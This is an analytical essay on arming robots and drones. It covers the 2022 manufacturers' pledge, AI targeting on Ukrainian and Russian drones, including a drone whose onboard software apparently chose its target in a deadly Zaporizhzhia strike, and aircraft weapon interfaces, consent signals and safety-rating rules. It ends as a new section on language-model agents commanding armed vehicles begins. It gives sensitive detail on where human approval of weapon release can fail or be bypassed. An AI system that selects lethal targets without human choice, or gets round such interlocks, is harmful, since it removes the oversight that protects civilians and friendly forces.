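Bomb-disposal robots are expensive and mostly belong to armies and police forces. The newer walking robots, many of them four-legged and about the size of a dog, are cheaper, easier to use and available to private buyers. They can climb stairs and cross rough ground. Some owners soon began to alter them. Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* notes that Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, appeared in videos of modifications that the company had not authorised.

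On 6 October 2022, six organisations published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. I-Connect007's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) lists the organisations as Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) says the letter followed a year of work and debate among colleagues in the field.

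The signatories worried mainly about weapons on robots that anyone can buy and that can reach places where people live and work, whether a person or a program steers them. They promised not to arm their own "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they write for advanced robotics, and not to help others do so (quoted in Fortune, 2022). They also said they would try to keep customers from arming the robots, according to *Not Weaponizing Robots* (Liarokapis, 2022), a short summary on a personal blog.

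The letter's promise covers general-purpose robots, so it does not clearly stop a signatory from designing a separate machine as a weapon. Liarokapis also notes that the companies did not object to technology that governments already used to defend themselves and enforce their laws. A police force with a bomb-disposal robot could argue that the Dallas tactic falls under that exception.

A manufacturer has the most influence before a sale, when it can ask what the robot is for and refuse to supply it. After the sale, it can withhold repairs and software updates from a customer who breaks the terms, if it finds out. But it can do little about a robot that a customer has resold, or one that works well enough without further help. Open Robotics has even less influence because many of its users are not customers it could turn away. It is best known for free, open-source software that runs on other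 companies' robots.

The robots' design adds to the difficulty, because makers build them to carry whatever the customer needs, and a mount that takes a camera or a mechanical arm may also take a gun. In 2009 Singer described iRobot's Warrior robot, which had a general-purpose port on top for sensors, a gun or loudspeakers. The company's long-term plan was to supply the platform and let other firms make the attachments, an approach that makes a robot more useful but gives up control over what people put on it.

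The pledge bound only the six companies that signed it. By 1 December, Michigan Tech (2022) had added a note to its page about the pledge, saying that a Chinese company had made a robot dog with a machine gun on its back and that a video showed a drone dropping it off. The manufacturer's video shows that a company could display an armed walking robot within weeks of the pledge, but it is not evidence that any army had bought the robot or that it worked in combat.

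Neither QinetiQ nor Northrop Grumman was among the six companies that first pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots, and companies like these have a serious case for not signing. When the Army asked for SWORDS, an armed robot, soldiers in Iraq were dying from gunfire, and the robot was meant to go round corners ahead of them. A maker that sells only to armed forces can also say that its customers, unlike private buyers, have commanders, rules of engagement and courts martial. If it refused to arm its robots, it would leave the work to a competitor, possibly one that takes less care over safety.

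That case is strongest for a robot like SWORDS, which the Army tested for two years before sending it abroad. It is weaker for a company that sells the same walking robot to armies, warehouses and hobbyists, because a gun mount developed for an army may fit the robots that warehouses and hobbyists already own. Robotics and Automation News' *Open letter* reports that the signatories also asked policymakers to prohibit the misuse of their robots. They did not claim that their promise alone could solve this.

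## Targeting software added to small drones in Ukraine

Unlike the Predator and the Dallas robot, which became weapons when someone attached a missile or an explosive charge to them, most of the small drones that Russia and Ukraine send at each other's troops are weapons from the start. Engineers on both sides have been adding software that guides the drone using its camera. In most cases the software flies the drone to a target that a pilot has marked, but in some newer drones it also picks the target. Software can take over that choice from a person without any change to the airframe or warhead.

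The most common type of small drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a cheap quadcopter. Its pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and, on an attack mission, usually flies it straight into the target. Ukrainian companies made more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper by Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS. She based it on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

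### Jamming near the target

A pilot steers an FPV drone by radio, and the enemy can jam the signal by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot can therefore steer a drone for miles and lose control of it in the last few seconds, when steering matters most. Russia also has larger jammers that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jamming frequently interferes with its drones too, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded its Unmanned Systems Forces.

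Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even when the link works, the pilot may react to events two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit. Software on the drone avoids these problems because it needs no link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates both countries' growing interest in machine vision (software that interprets camera images) to at least mid-2023.

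### From steering the drone to naming an area

With manual steering, the pilot finds the target on the drone's video feed, decides to attack it and controls the drone until it hits. If the link between pilot and drone fails, the attack usually fails too.

With lock-on, the pilot still finds the target and decides to attack it, but then marks it on the screen and lets software fly the drone. CSIS describes one widely used Ukrainian system, the VGI-9, in which the software follows the marked point until impact, even if the radio link fails. While the link works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards a weaker part of a tank. In a similar product from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. The company's add-on costs about $50 to $100 and fits the most common kinds of FPV drone.

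With lock-on, software already steers the drone at the end of its flight. But a person has first looked at a particular truck and decided to attack it, and the software only has to keep following that truck.

With area targeting, a person sends the drone to a place, and software compares the camera's images with the kinds of object it was trained to recognise. The drone attacks a match, even if no person has seen that target first. In 2025 this was mostly an ambition. The Fourth Law hoped to combine its guidance with automatic bomb release and target recognition, so that a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. Later stages of its plan included drones that would take off by themselves to stop incoming ones. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, was also developing a drone that could find and attack targets on its own. Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against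 Russia, humans still call the shots* reported Bondar's view that year that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine.

By mid-2026, several accounts described drones with greater autonomy. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence-intelligence company Janes, said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they found them. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could use AI to navigate and strike. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reported this but cautioned that it might not be true. Kateryna Bondar now thinks Russia has probably used a fully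 autonomous system in combat, according to the episode notes for The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*.

Such claims need checking one at a time because, as Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* warns, people often apply the word "autonomous" to machines that only follow pre-programmed steps. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all of the machines remotely. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone, reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route by itself, but operators still mainly guided the final approach by hand when CSIS described it.

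### How much the software improves the hit rate

The best-known figures come from the same 2025 paper, in which CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The paper describes this as making a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but its ranges allow for a factor of anywhere from 3.5 to 8.

Frontline operators gave Bondar a similar baseline. They said most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeeded only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically managed 30 to 50 per cent. If guided drones really succeed 70 to 80 per cent of the time, the software multiplies a skilled pilot's success rate by 1.4 to 2.7, much less than it does a poor pilot's.

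The paper also says that one or two guided drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form, so it is weak support for the percentages. At a success rate of 10 to 20 per cent, an army needs five to ten drones on average for each success, and at 70 to 80 per cent it needs fewer than two.

The people who supplied these figures had reasons to be optimistic. The manufacturers sell the software, and the Ukrainian military wants more of it. Bondar is a former adviser to Ukraine's government, as Nover notes. The figures may be right, but they are estimates from interviews, not results from a controlled trial. A fair test would send the same pilots against the same targets through the same jamming, with and without the software. In combat, pilots may use lock-on mostly on large targets they can see clearly, which they would have hit more often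 anyway.

The standard for success is also loose. Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of its target, so it will probably hit a tank but may not hit a spot where the strike would destroy it.

The low figures for manual steering are easier to believe, because operators had little reason to exaggerate their own failures. Software that works through jamming should help, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it produced that year, so experience with them was still limited. Jamming, decoys and software may all have changed since then, so the old rates may not describe the drones of 2026.

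The CSIS percentages are also of little use for judging area targeting. They measure how often a drone reaches its target, and a drone can fly accurately into something its software has wrongly identified. Commanders would need to know how often the software picks the wrong object.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front line. It hit the wall of a building next to the station and exploded. The Polish newspaper report *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in Rzeczpospolita, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukraine's state news agency had initially reported two deaths and nine injuries, according to Outlook India.

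The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. Its sources were Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this drone and others of the same model, the Molniya. They concluded that Russian operators sent the drone to the petrol station and that its onboard software then chose what to hit there, probably the propane tanks. Meduza, an independent Russian news site, summarises the investigation and sets out their reasons in *NYT* (2026).

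The Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that no pilot was watching the video and marking a target. But it doesn't show that software chose the target, because, as Rzeczpospolita points out, a drone without an antenna could be following a route programmed before launch.

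The investigators also found a small computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, inside the drones. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two Molniyas that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product. The company says it makes the computer for civilian uses and does not sell it in Russia, though buyers there can get one through middlemen for a few hundred dollars. The computer can run software that recognises objects, but its presence does not show what the Russian software was doing. CSIS also found Jetson Orin computers in the Vector reconnaissance drones that Quantum Systems supplies to Ukraine, and Quantum Systems says people make the final decisions.

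The strongest evidence is the files on the computer, which the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian experts found images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course without satellite navigation. They also found code that they said showed which kinds of object its makers had trained the drone to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects.

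Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing autonomous AI drones around Zaporizhzhia since May, and they had found similar wreckage before 6 July. Local services said the targets included fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites.

The evidence still has gaps. The New York Times showed the computers from two other drones, but not the wreckage of the one that killed three people. The code shows what the software could do, but proving what it did on 6 July would take a record of what it detected and selected in the drone's last seconds. The drone hit a wall, so the claim that it was aiming for the propane tanks is also an inference. The people who examined the wreckage were working for or with one side in the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that its drones choose their own targets.

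Bondar said that if the findings were confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI targeting. The Insider's headline, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), omits that condition. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

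Together, the missing antennas and the code make it likely that Russia was flying drones that could select their own targets. It is less certain that the drone at the petrol station did so.

These deaths may not be the first of their kind in the war. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relaying a New Scientist report, describes a one-off test about two years earlier near Bakhmut. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and the drones killed two Russian soldiers. The account relies on the word of a Ukrainian company that makes such drones. If it is true, the test took place before Bondar said there were no killer robots on the battlefield, though she was talking about weapons in regular use.

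People made important decisions in Zaporizhzhia, even if software made the last one. Someone decided to send an armed drone to a petrol station, and someone trained the software on propane tanks. A pilot steering the drone could have hit the same tanks and killed the same three people, but could also have seen them on the video and turned away. Because the drone had no radio link, nobody could watch its video or change its course after the Russians launched it.

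### The same drone with different software

Ukrainian manufacturers sell guidance as an add-on, a computer chip and sometimes a camera in a package smaller than a bar of soap. The same package can go on ground vehicles, gun turrets and many kinds of drone. Once a drone has a suitable camera and computer, new software alone may move it from lock-on to area targeting. Its range, speed and explosive can stay the same, and its pilot may launch it the same way, but the pilot no longer knows which truck or building it will hit. Under US policy, that change makes the drone autonomous rather than semi-autonomous.

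An outside inspector would have trouble telling whether a drone's software follows a marked truck or searches for one, because the camera and computer look the same in both cases. The drone's behaviour in flight may not help either, because a drone that has locked on and then lost its link also finishes its attack without a pilot. A missing antenna suggests that nobody can intervene, but a drone with an antenna may still pick its own targets.

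The inspector would have to read the software, which armies have good reasons to hide. Bondar's interviewees said an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, so Ukraine encrypts the software to keep its lead. That encryption would also keep out a neutral inspector. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that some of the drones had not exploded and that the Russians had left the files readable. Russia could prevent similar investigations by encrypting its next version.

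Ukrainian engineers often retrain their drones' targeting software to deal with new decoys and camouflage. An inspector who approved a drone could therefore not be sure what it would attack after an update later the same day. An investigator might learn more from records of who marked each target than from the drone itself, but the armies fighting the war control those records.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper, argues that governments should treat the software that selects targets and determines when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Regulators would then have to examine the component that matters, which is also the hardest for an outsider to see.

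### The military case and the humanitarian objection

Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, so Ukrainian commanders want machines to take over as much of the fighting as possible. Guidance software also makes pilots easier to train. They can learn to operate a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, much less time than it takes to learn to fly an FPV drone by hand.

Lock-on provides most of these advantages while a person still picks the target. Ukraine's recognition software can lock onto a target from an average of about 1 kilometre in combat, while a portable Russian jammer reaches only 200 to 300 metres. In good conditions, a pilot can therefore mark the target before the drone enters the jammed area. This makes local jamming a much better reason to let software finish the flight than to let it choose what to attack.

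The case for area targeting is stronger at long range or under wide-area jamming, when no pilot can see the drone's video. An army can choose a fixed target such as a refinery in advance, but it cannot know where a supply truck will be when the drone arrives. Hornet drones have hit such trucks on the roads to Crimea, and George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told the BBC that Ukraine's growing drone capabilities were helping to push Russian logistics further from the front, according to Teslova. Without area targeting, Ukraine would have to give up some of those attacks.

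The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects that a person who launches such a weapon may not know which object it will strike, or when. Software may misidentify a vehicle, and civilians may enter the area after launch. Outlook India explains that the laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take feasible precautions to protect them. This is difficult for someone who cannot see the target.

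Better recognition would solve only part of this problem. ZIR's software can tell infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks apart, but recognising a minivan does not reveal who is inside, and a soldier trying to surrender may still look like infantry. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the software compares images with stored examples and steers accordingly, without understanding the situation as an operator does. Another expert quoted there warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could make an error on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

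Supporters can reply that human pilots make mistakes too, especially when tired or under fire, and that software can sometimes identify decoys that fool people. These are good reasons to have software advise the pilot, but they do not show that it should decide alone, and the published hit rates cannot show that either.

The objection is stronger in some cases than in others. A drone that intercepts other drones is unlikely to mistake a person for its target. At a petrol station, a drone's software could recognise a propane tank correctly, and the strike could still kill customers standing nearby. The ICRC has called for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those designed to target people, with strict limits on the rest. On 25 August 2026, its president and the UN Secretary-General repeated their call for international rules, ahead of talks in Geneva that November.

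### What Ukraine and Russia say about human approval

Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS examined its policy in 2025. Ukraine's stated approach was to have people decide whether to attack and to automate as much of the rest as possible. In June 2026, its defence ministry described a similar arrangement for new drones that intercept Russian attack drones. The operator selects the target and gives the command to engage, and software then guides the interceptor.

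Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were also testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently. Meduza reports that no deaths from attacks using it had been reported by late August. One expert in UNN's article says AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukraine's drone units make public.

Ukraine could say that this still fits its policy because a person decides to launch the drone and chooses the area. But "human approval" could then mean approving attacks on anything that looks like a military truck along a stretch of road. The interceptor rule is stricter because the operator must select the particular drone to attack.

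Russia does not appear to have published a comparable statement about who must approve a drone strike. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar's April 2026 paper for CSIS, finds that Russian strategies at every level treat AI and uncrewed systems as priorities but most often describe them in civilian or dual-use terms. Without a published rule, outsiders cannot tell whether the unit that sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia was following Russian policy or going beyond it.

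## Common weapon interfaces and interchangeable software in combat drones

Ukrainian companies sell guidance packages that fit many kinds of cheap drone. The US Air Force is using shared technical standards to seek a similar freedom to mix parts on jet-powered drones that carry air-to-air missiles. One company can build the aircraft, another the missile and a third the program that runs the mission. That could save years of engineering, but it also means that a new program can control a weapon already in service without anyone altering the weapon.

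### What passes between an aircraft and its weapon

Engineers use the term "store" for anything an aircraft carries under its wings or in a weapons bay, such as a missile, camera pod or fuel tank. Manufacturers once gave new stores their own kinds of connection, which complicated the aircraft equipment that monitors and controls them. The Pentagon responded with MIL-STD-1760, a standard for the electrical connection between aircraft and store. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1760D, Department of Defense Interface Standard* (2003) covers the connection at the aircraft's mounting points, on the weapon and on any rack in between.

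Once the ground crew has attached a guided weapon, the aircraft's computer identifies it, so that the software doesn't treat a fuel tank as a bomb. The weapon sends the computer its status, including any faults. Before an attack, the computer sends the weapon target data, such as coordinates. It then commands release.

The release command travels over the same data channel as routine messages, so a software fault could in principle send it by mistake. MIL-STD-1760 guards against this with release consent, a separate signal that the weapon must receive before it acts on a command to launch or arm. Because the weapon needs both the command and the consent, an error on one path should not be enough to fire it.

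The rack can add another barrier. A bomb-rack specification on the reference site eMilSpec requires an interlock that blocks both the electrical release circuit and the mechanical latch. (Nuclear weapons have stricter interlocks, some of which need a code.)

Requiring both a command and a consent signal is safer than requiring one signal only if the two have separate origins. In a crewed fighter, consent can depend on a switch the pilot operates. On a drone, the operator's decision arrives by radio, and onboard equipment must convert it into a consent signal. If one computer produces both the command and the consent, a single fault can generate both. The consent signal is also the same whether a person or a program originated it, so its arrival at the missile does not prove that a person consented.

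### What a common interface saves

Integration remains complicated even with a shared electrical connection. *MIL-STD-1760 Application Guidelines* (1991), an Air Force manual on implementing the standard, is 406 pages long. Engineers also had to add code for each new weapon to the aircraft's main software, which the Air Force updates in cycles. A weapon that missed one update had to wait for the next.

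The Universal Armament Interface standardises the software interface between aircraft and weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) gives its purpose as letting engineers add weapons independently of the aircraft's software update cycles. In its budget request for 2020, the U.S. Air Force put the average saving at six years and $22 million for each combination of aircraft and weapon. By then the F-15E and some models of the F-16 used the interface.

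The Air Force gave those figures while asking Congress for money, so they may overstate the savings. But large savings are plausible because weapons integration is slow. On the F-35 fighter, it has recently averaged more than 90 months.

The interface also has a narrower reach than its name suggests. Open Arsenal's *Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA)*, a guide to the military's weapon standards, explains that engineers designed the interface mainly for attacks on ground targets. The Air Force was still working to adopt it in April 2024, when a general issued a memo on its "implementation priority", according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Weapons News*.

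One advantage of the old update cycles was that they gave engineers a regular occasion to test the aircraft's software and weapons together. If a weapon can be added between updates, someone has to decide separately when to run that test.

### Two aircraft and the programs that run them

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters and, at first, mainly fight other aircraft. General Atomics, which also made the Predator, began flying one of the two prototypes, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025. Anduril, a newer defence company, began flying the other, the YFQ-44A, that October. The Air Force asked for nearly $1 billion to buy CCAs in fiscal 2027 and another $1.37 billion for research and development (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*).

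Both prototypes derive from aircraft designed for other purposes. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that Anduril based its design on a drone meant to play the enemy in pilot training. General Atomics used the XQ-67A, a jet for carrying sensors, as a flying prototype for its own entry. But the Air Force wanted the CCA for combat from the start, so firing a missile is within the original design scope of these aircraft, unlike in the Predator's case. It is less clear which software will end up controlling them.

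In September 2025, Breaking Defense's *RTX, Shield AI picked to give Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomous capabilities* reported, citing unnamed sources, that companies other than the aircraft makers would supply the mission autonomy software. This software decides what a drone does on a mission and is separate from the software that keeps it stable. The defence company RTX would write it for the YFQ-42A, and the start-up Shield AI for the YFQ-44A. The Air Force confirmed both suppliers in February 2026.

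Both programs connect to their aircraft through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA, a government-owned set of common rules. A supplier that follows them should not have to rewrite its program for every airframe, and the Air Force should not have to depend on one supplier. Air Force Times' *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* quotes the service's aim of putting the best algorithms "on any A-GRA compliant platform, regardless of the vendor".

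In February, interchangeable software was still more of a plan than a result. The Air Force had paired each supplier with one aircraft, which showed that both suppliers' programs could use the same architecture, but not that either could move to the other aircraft. The official announcement may also have overstated progress. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* says both suppliers were already flight testing. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* reports that only the program from Collins Aerospace, an RTX subsidiary, had flown, and that Shield AI expected to start "in the coming months".

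A slide from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center shows A-GRA alongside the Universal Armament Interface and other weapon standards, as parts of one open design. If that design works, the Air Force could replace the software, the aircraft or the weapon without rebuilding the other two. Software could then, without anyone breaking a rule, gain control of a missile its programmers never considered.

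### The missile tests

The Air Force armed its Collaborative Combat Aircraft in stages. In February 2026 it showed one of them, the YFQ-44A, carrying an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that crewed fighters already use. Testers first checked how the aircraft handled with the missile attached, then checked the data link between the two and confirmed in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026).

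On 15 July the US Air Force announced that the YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 AMRAAM. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, quotes Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice-president, describing the sequence. The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to attack, and it fired.

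Stassis reports that the missile was inert, and the target existed only as data. The shot was evidence that the aircraft could release a missile on command, but not that its software could tell a hostile aircraft from a friendly one. It is also weak evidence that an outside supplier's program can manage a missile, because Shushnar credited Anduril's own software and didn't mention Shield AI.

The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November, from an internal weapons bay. The Air Force had awarded production contracts for both aircraft in June, before this firing campaign began, and Rogoway reports that it wants at least 500 by 2032. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) places the shot at the China Lake range, where the Predator had also fired its first missile.

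Australia had already gone further. On 8 December 2025 an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone that Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 over the Woomera range. (Turkey's Kizilelma drone had also fired at a real target drone shortly before, using a Turkish missile.)

Boeing (2025) describes how three aircraft worked together to fire on a target. The crew of a Super Hornet fighter identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft received the data. An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, was in charge of the drone, an MQ-28. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

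This shot tested the whole chain better than either American shot because it used a real target. It also shows that the person who authorises an attack may rely on another aircraft's sensors. If the Super Hornet's crew had tracked the wrong aircraft, the shared data would have carried their mistake to the E-7A and the drone. The E-7A's own powerful radar might have exposed the error. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no comparable second view of their target.

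Boeing says the team integrated, tested and fired the missile in under eight months, and credits open architectures for part of the speed. An officer quoted on the Australian Department of Defence (2025) website says it took nine months from idea to execution. Firing one missile on a range takes much less work than clearing a weapon for combat, so neither figure is comparable with the F-35's 90 months.

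### Who authorises a shot

In July the Air Force said that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons". It said the decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command of the aircraft at all times. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) notes that the service had given this assurance before.

In the same press release, General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes for the Pentagon, said the tests showed that CCA "can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

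These statements are compatible if the operator chooses a particular aircraft to attack and the software then flies the drone into position and times the launch. Shushnar's description of the July test fits that reading. But "parameters" could also mean an area of sky and a type of aircraft, with the drone allowed to fire at anything that matches. As with area targeting in Ukraine, a person would still have made a decision but would not have chosen the particular target. Such a drone would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's 2023 definitions, even if the Air Force called it something else.

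The Australian accounts are no more precise. Boeing calls the Woomera shot an "autonomous weapon engagement", although a person authorised it. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* reports that officials said people gave the aircraft high-level commands and did not fly it by hand. It adds that neither Boeing nor the government had released the full control scheme, so outsiders can't tell how specific the E-7A operator's authorisation was or whether the operator could have withdrawn it.

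Keeping an operator in command "at all times" also requires a working radio link, which any capable air force would try to jam. The designers must decide in advance whether the drone carries on or stops if the link fails after the operator orders an attack but before the missile leaves. Carrying on has the same military appeal as lock-on has for Ukrainian pilots, since the operator has already picked the target. But it means nobody can call off the shot if the target turns out to be friendly. Neither the Air Force nor Boeing addressed this when announcing the tests.

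### How a change of job changes the safety rating

Whether a person can intervene also affects how thoroughly engineers have to test the software. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a mechanical part will fail, but MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 standard practice for system safety, does not allow that approach for software. The standard's reason, as quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, is that programs are usually specific to one application and have no comparable reliability figures. Engineers instead grade software by how much control it has and how bad the result of a failure could be.

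The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* combines the two in a grid, reproduced in slides from NDIA, a defence-industry association. The grid's levels run from 1, which requires the most work, to 5, which requires none.

| Degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
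| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A failure is catastrophic if it could kill someone. Software is autonomous in this grid if nothing can reliably stop it before it causes an accident, and semi-autonomous if an independent safeguard has time to act. The Pentagon's weapons policy defines both terms differently. "Redundant fault tolerant" software can issue a command, but a person or another device must complete it, and there must be several independent safeguards. Influential software only supplies information to an operator.

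A program might choose which of several aircraft a drone follows. On an unarmed drone with a camera, nobody checks the program's choice, so its control is autonomous. If it picks the wrong aircraft, the Air Force gets a useless video. Because that failure is negligible, the grid puts the program at level 4, where engineers only have to run safety-specific tests.

Now suppose the Air Force puts the same program on a drone with a missile, and the drone fires at whichever aircraft the program picks. A wrong choice could kill a friendly pilot, so the failure is catastrophic and the rating changes to level 1, the strictest. Engineers must now analyse the program's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth, even though the same code previously got nearly the lightest treatment.

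The rating applies only to this function. Software that keeps the drone in the air could already be at level 1 when the drone is unarmed, because a crash could kill people on the ground.

Adding an operator who must approve each shot can lower the program's rating. If the approval completes the command and there are several independent safeguards, the program moves to level 2. If engineers decide that the program only informs the operator, it moves to level 3, and they no longer have to analyse its design or code. A developer who wants to save time has a reason to overstate the operator's role.

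The crew of the Patriot battery in Kuwait had to approve the launch, but they had little to go on beyond the software's own label. Grading the software as merely influential would have matched the procedure in the manual but understated how much the software determined the launch in practice.

The standard makes it hard to carry an old rating over to a new aircraft. Engineers assign a software function's control category "in context with its system behavior", according to the definition quoted in NDIA training slides. According to the slides, the standard also covers reused and government-supplied software. If engineers skip the required work, they must assign the hazard a risk level from the standard, which is high for level 1 software, according to another NDIA briefing.

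But the grid only sets how thoroughly engineers must check the software, and they may still miss the fault. Reading code is less useful when the program is a neural network, because its behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned in training. *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, from the online Pentagon purchasing guide AcqNotes, says that safety assessments must cover AI and autonomous weapon systems, which is broader than checking the code.

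Somebody also has to notice that the program's job has changed, and a common interface can make this harder. Engineers who build a custom link between a program and a missile will almost certainly notice the change. With a common interface, the link may already exist, and a technician might only have to change a setting.

### More combinations, but one place to block them

Suppose an air force has two types of drone, two mission programs and three weapons, all following common standards. That gives 12 possible combinations, and a third program brings the total to 18. Testers are unlikely to examine each combination as closely as they would a single system designed as a whole, and some combinations may be ones that nobody meant to allow.

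The difficulty of connecting a weapon to a drone was an accidental safeguard. When the work took years and millions of dollars, somebody had to want that combination badly, and other people had time to object. Even Big Safari, an Air Force program that modifies aircraft quickly, needed months to arm the Predator. When the connection already exists, people have to object before someone installs the software.

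A common interface gives engineers one place to put an interlock. The interlock could block any pairing of program and weapon that officials have not approved, and any release command that lacks an operator's consent. With custom connections, engineers would have to design and test a separate interlock for each pairing, and would probably do each one less well.

The aircraft could also log every command at the same point, recording which program sent it, which target it named, and whether an operator had approved it. Such a log would have helped the investigators in Zaporizhzhia, if they could have recovered and trusted it.

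A mistake in a shared interlock would affect every aircraft that used it, and an intruder who got past it on one aircraft might be able to do so on all of them. The interlock works only if no program can reach the weapon by another route. It can check whether a command is authorised, but not whether the target is hostile. The command that killed the Tornado's crew would have passed, because the people who sent it had the authority to fire.

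The benefits of common interfaces still justify their use, provided that an interlock blocks every new combination of software and weapon until someone has tested and approved it. An interface that accepts any program whose messages are in the right format would remove the delays that gave reviewers time to object, without adding a check to replace them.

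## Language-model agents that direct armed vehicles

A common interface lets a new program command a weapon already in service, but engineers must still write the program and decide in advance what it should do. A large language model can take over part of that work. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text, and the same model can then summarise a report, write computer code or follow a new instruction. Several companies are using them to turn a commander's spoken or written order into instructions for groups of drones and ground vehicles, some of which carry explosives.

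### From a sentence to a command

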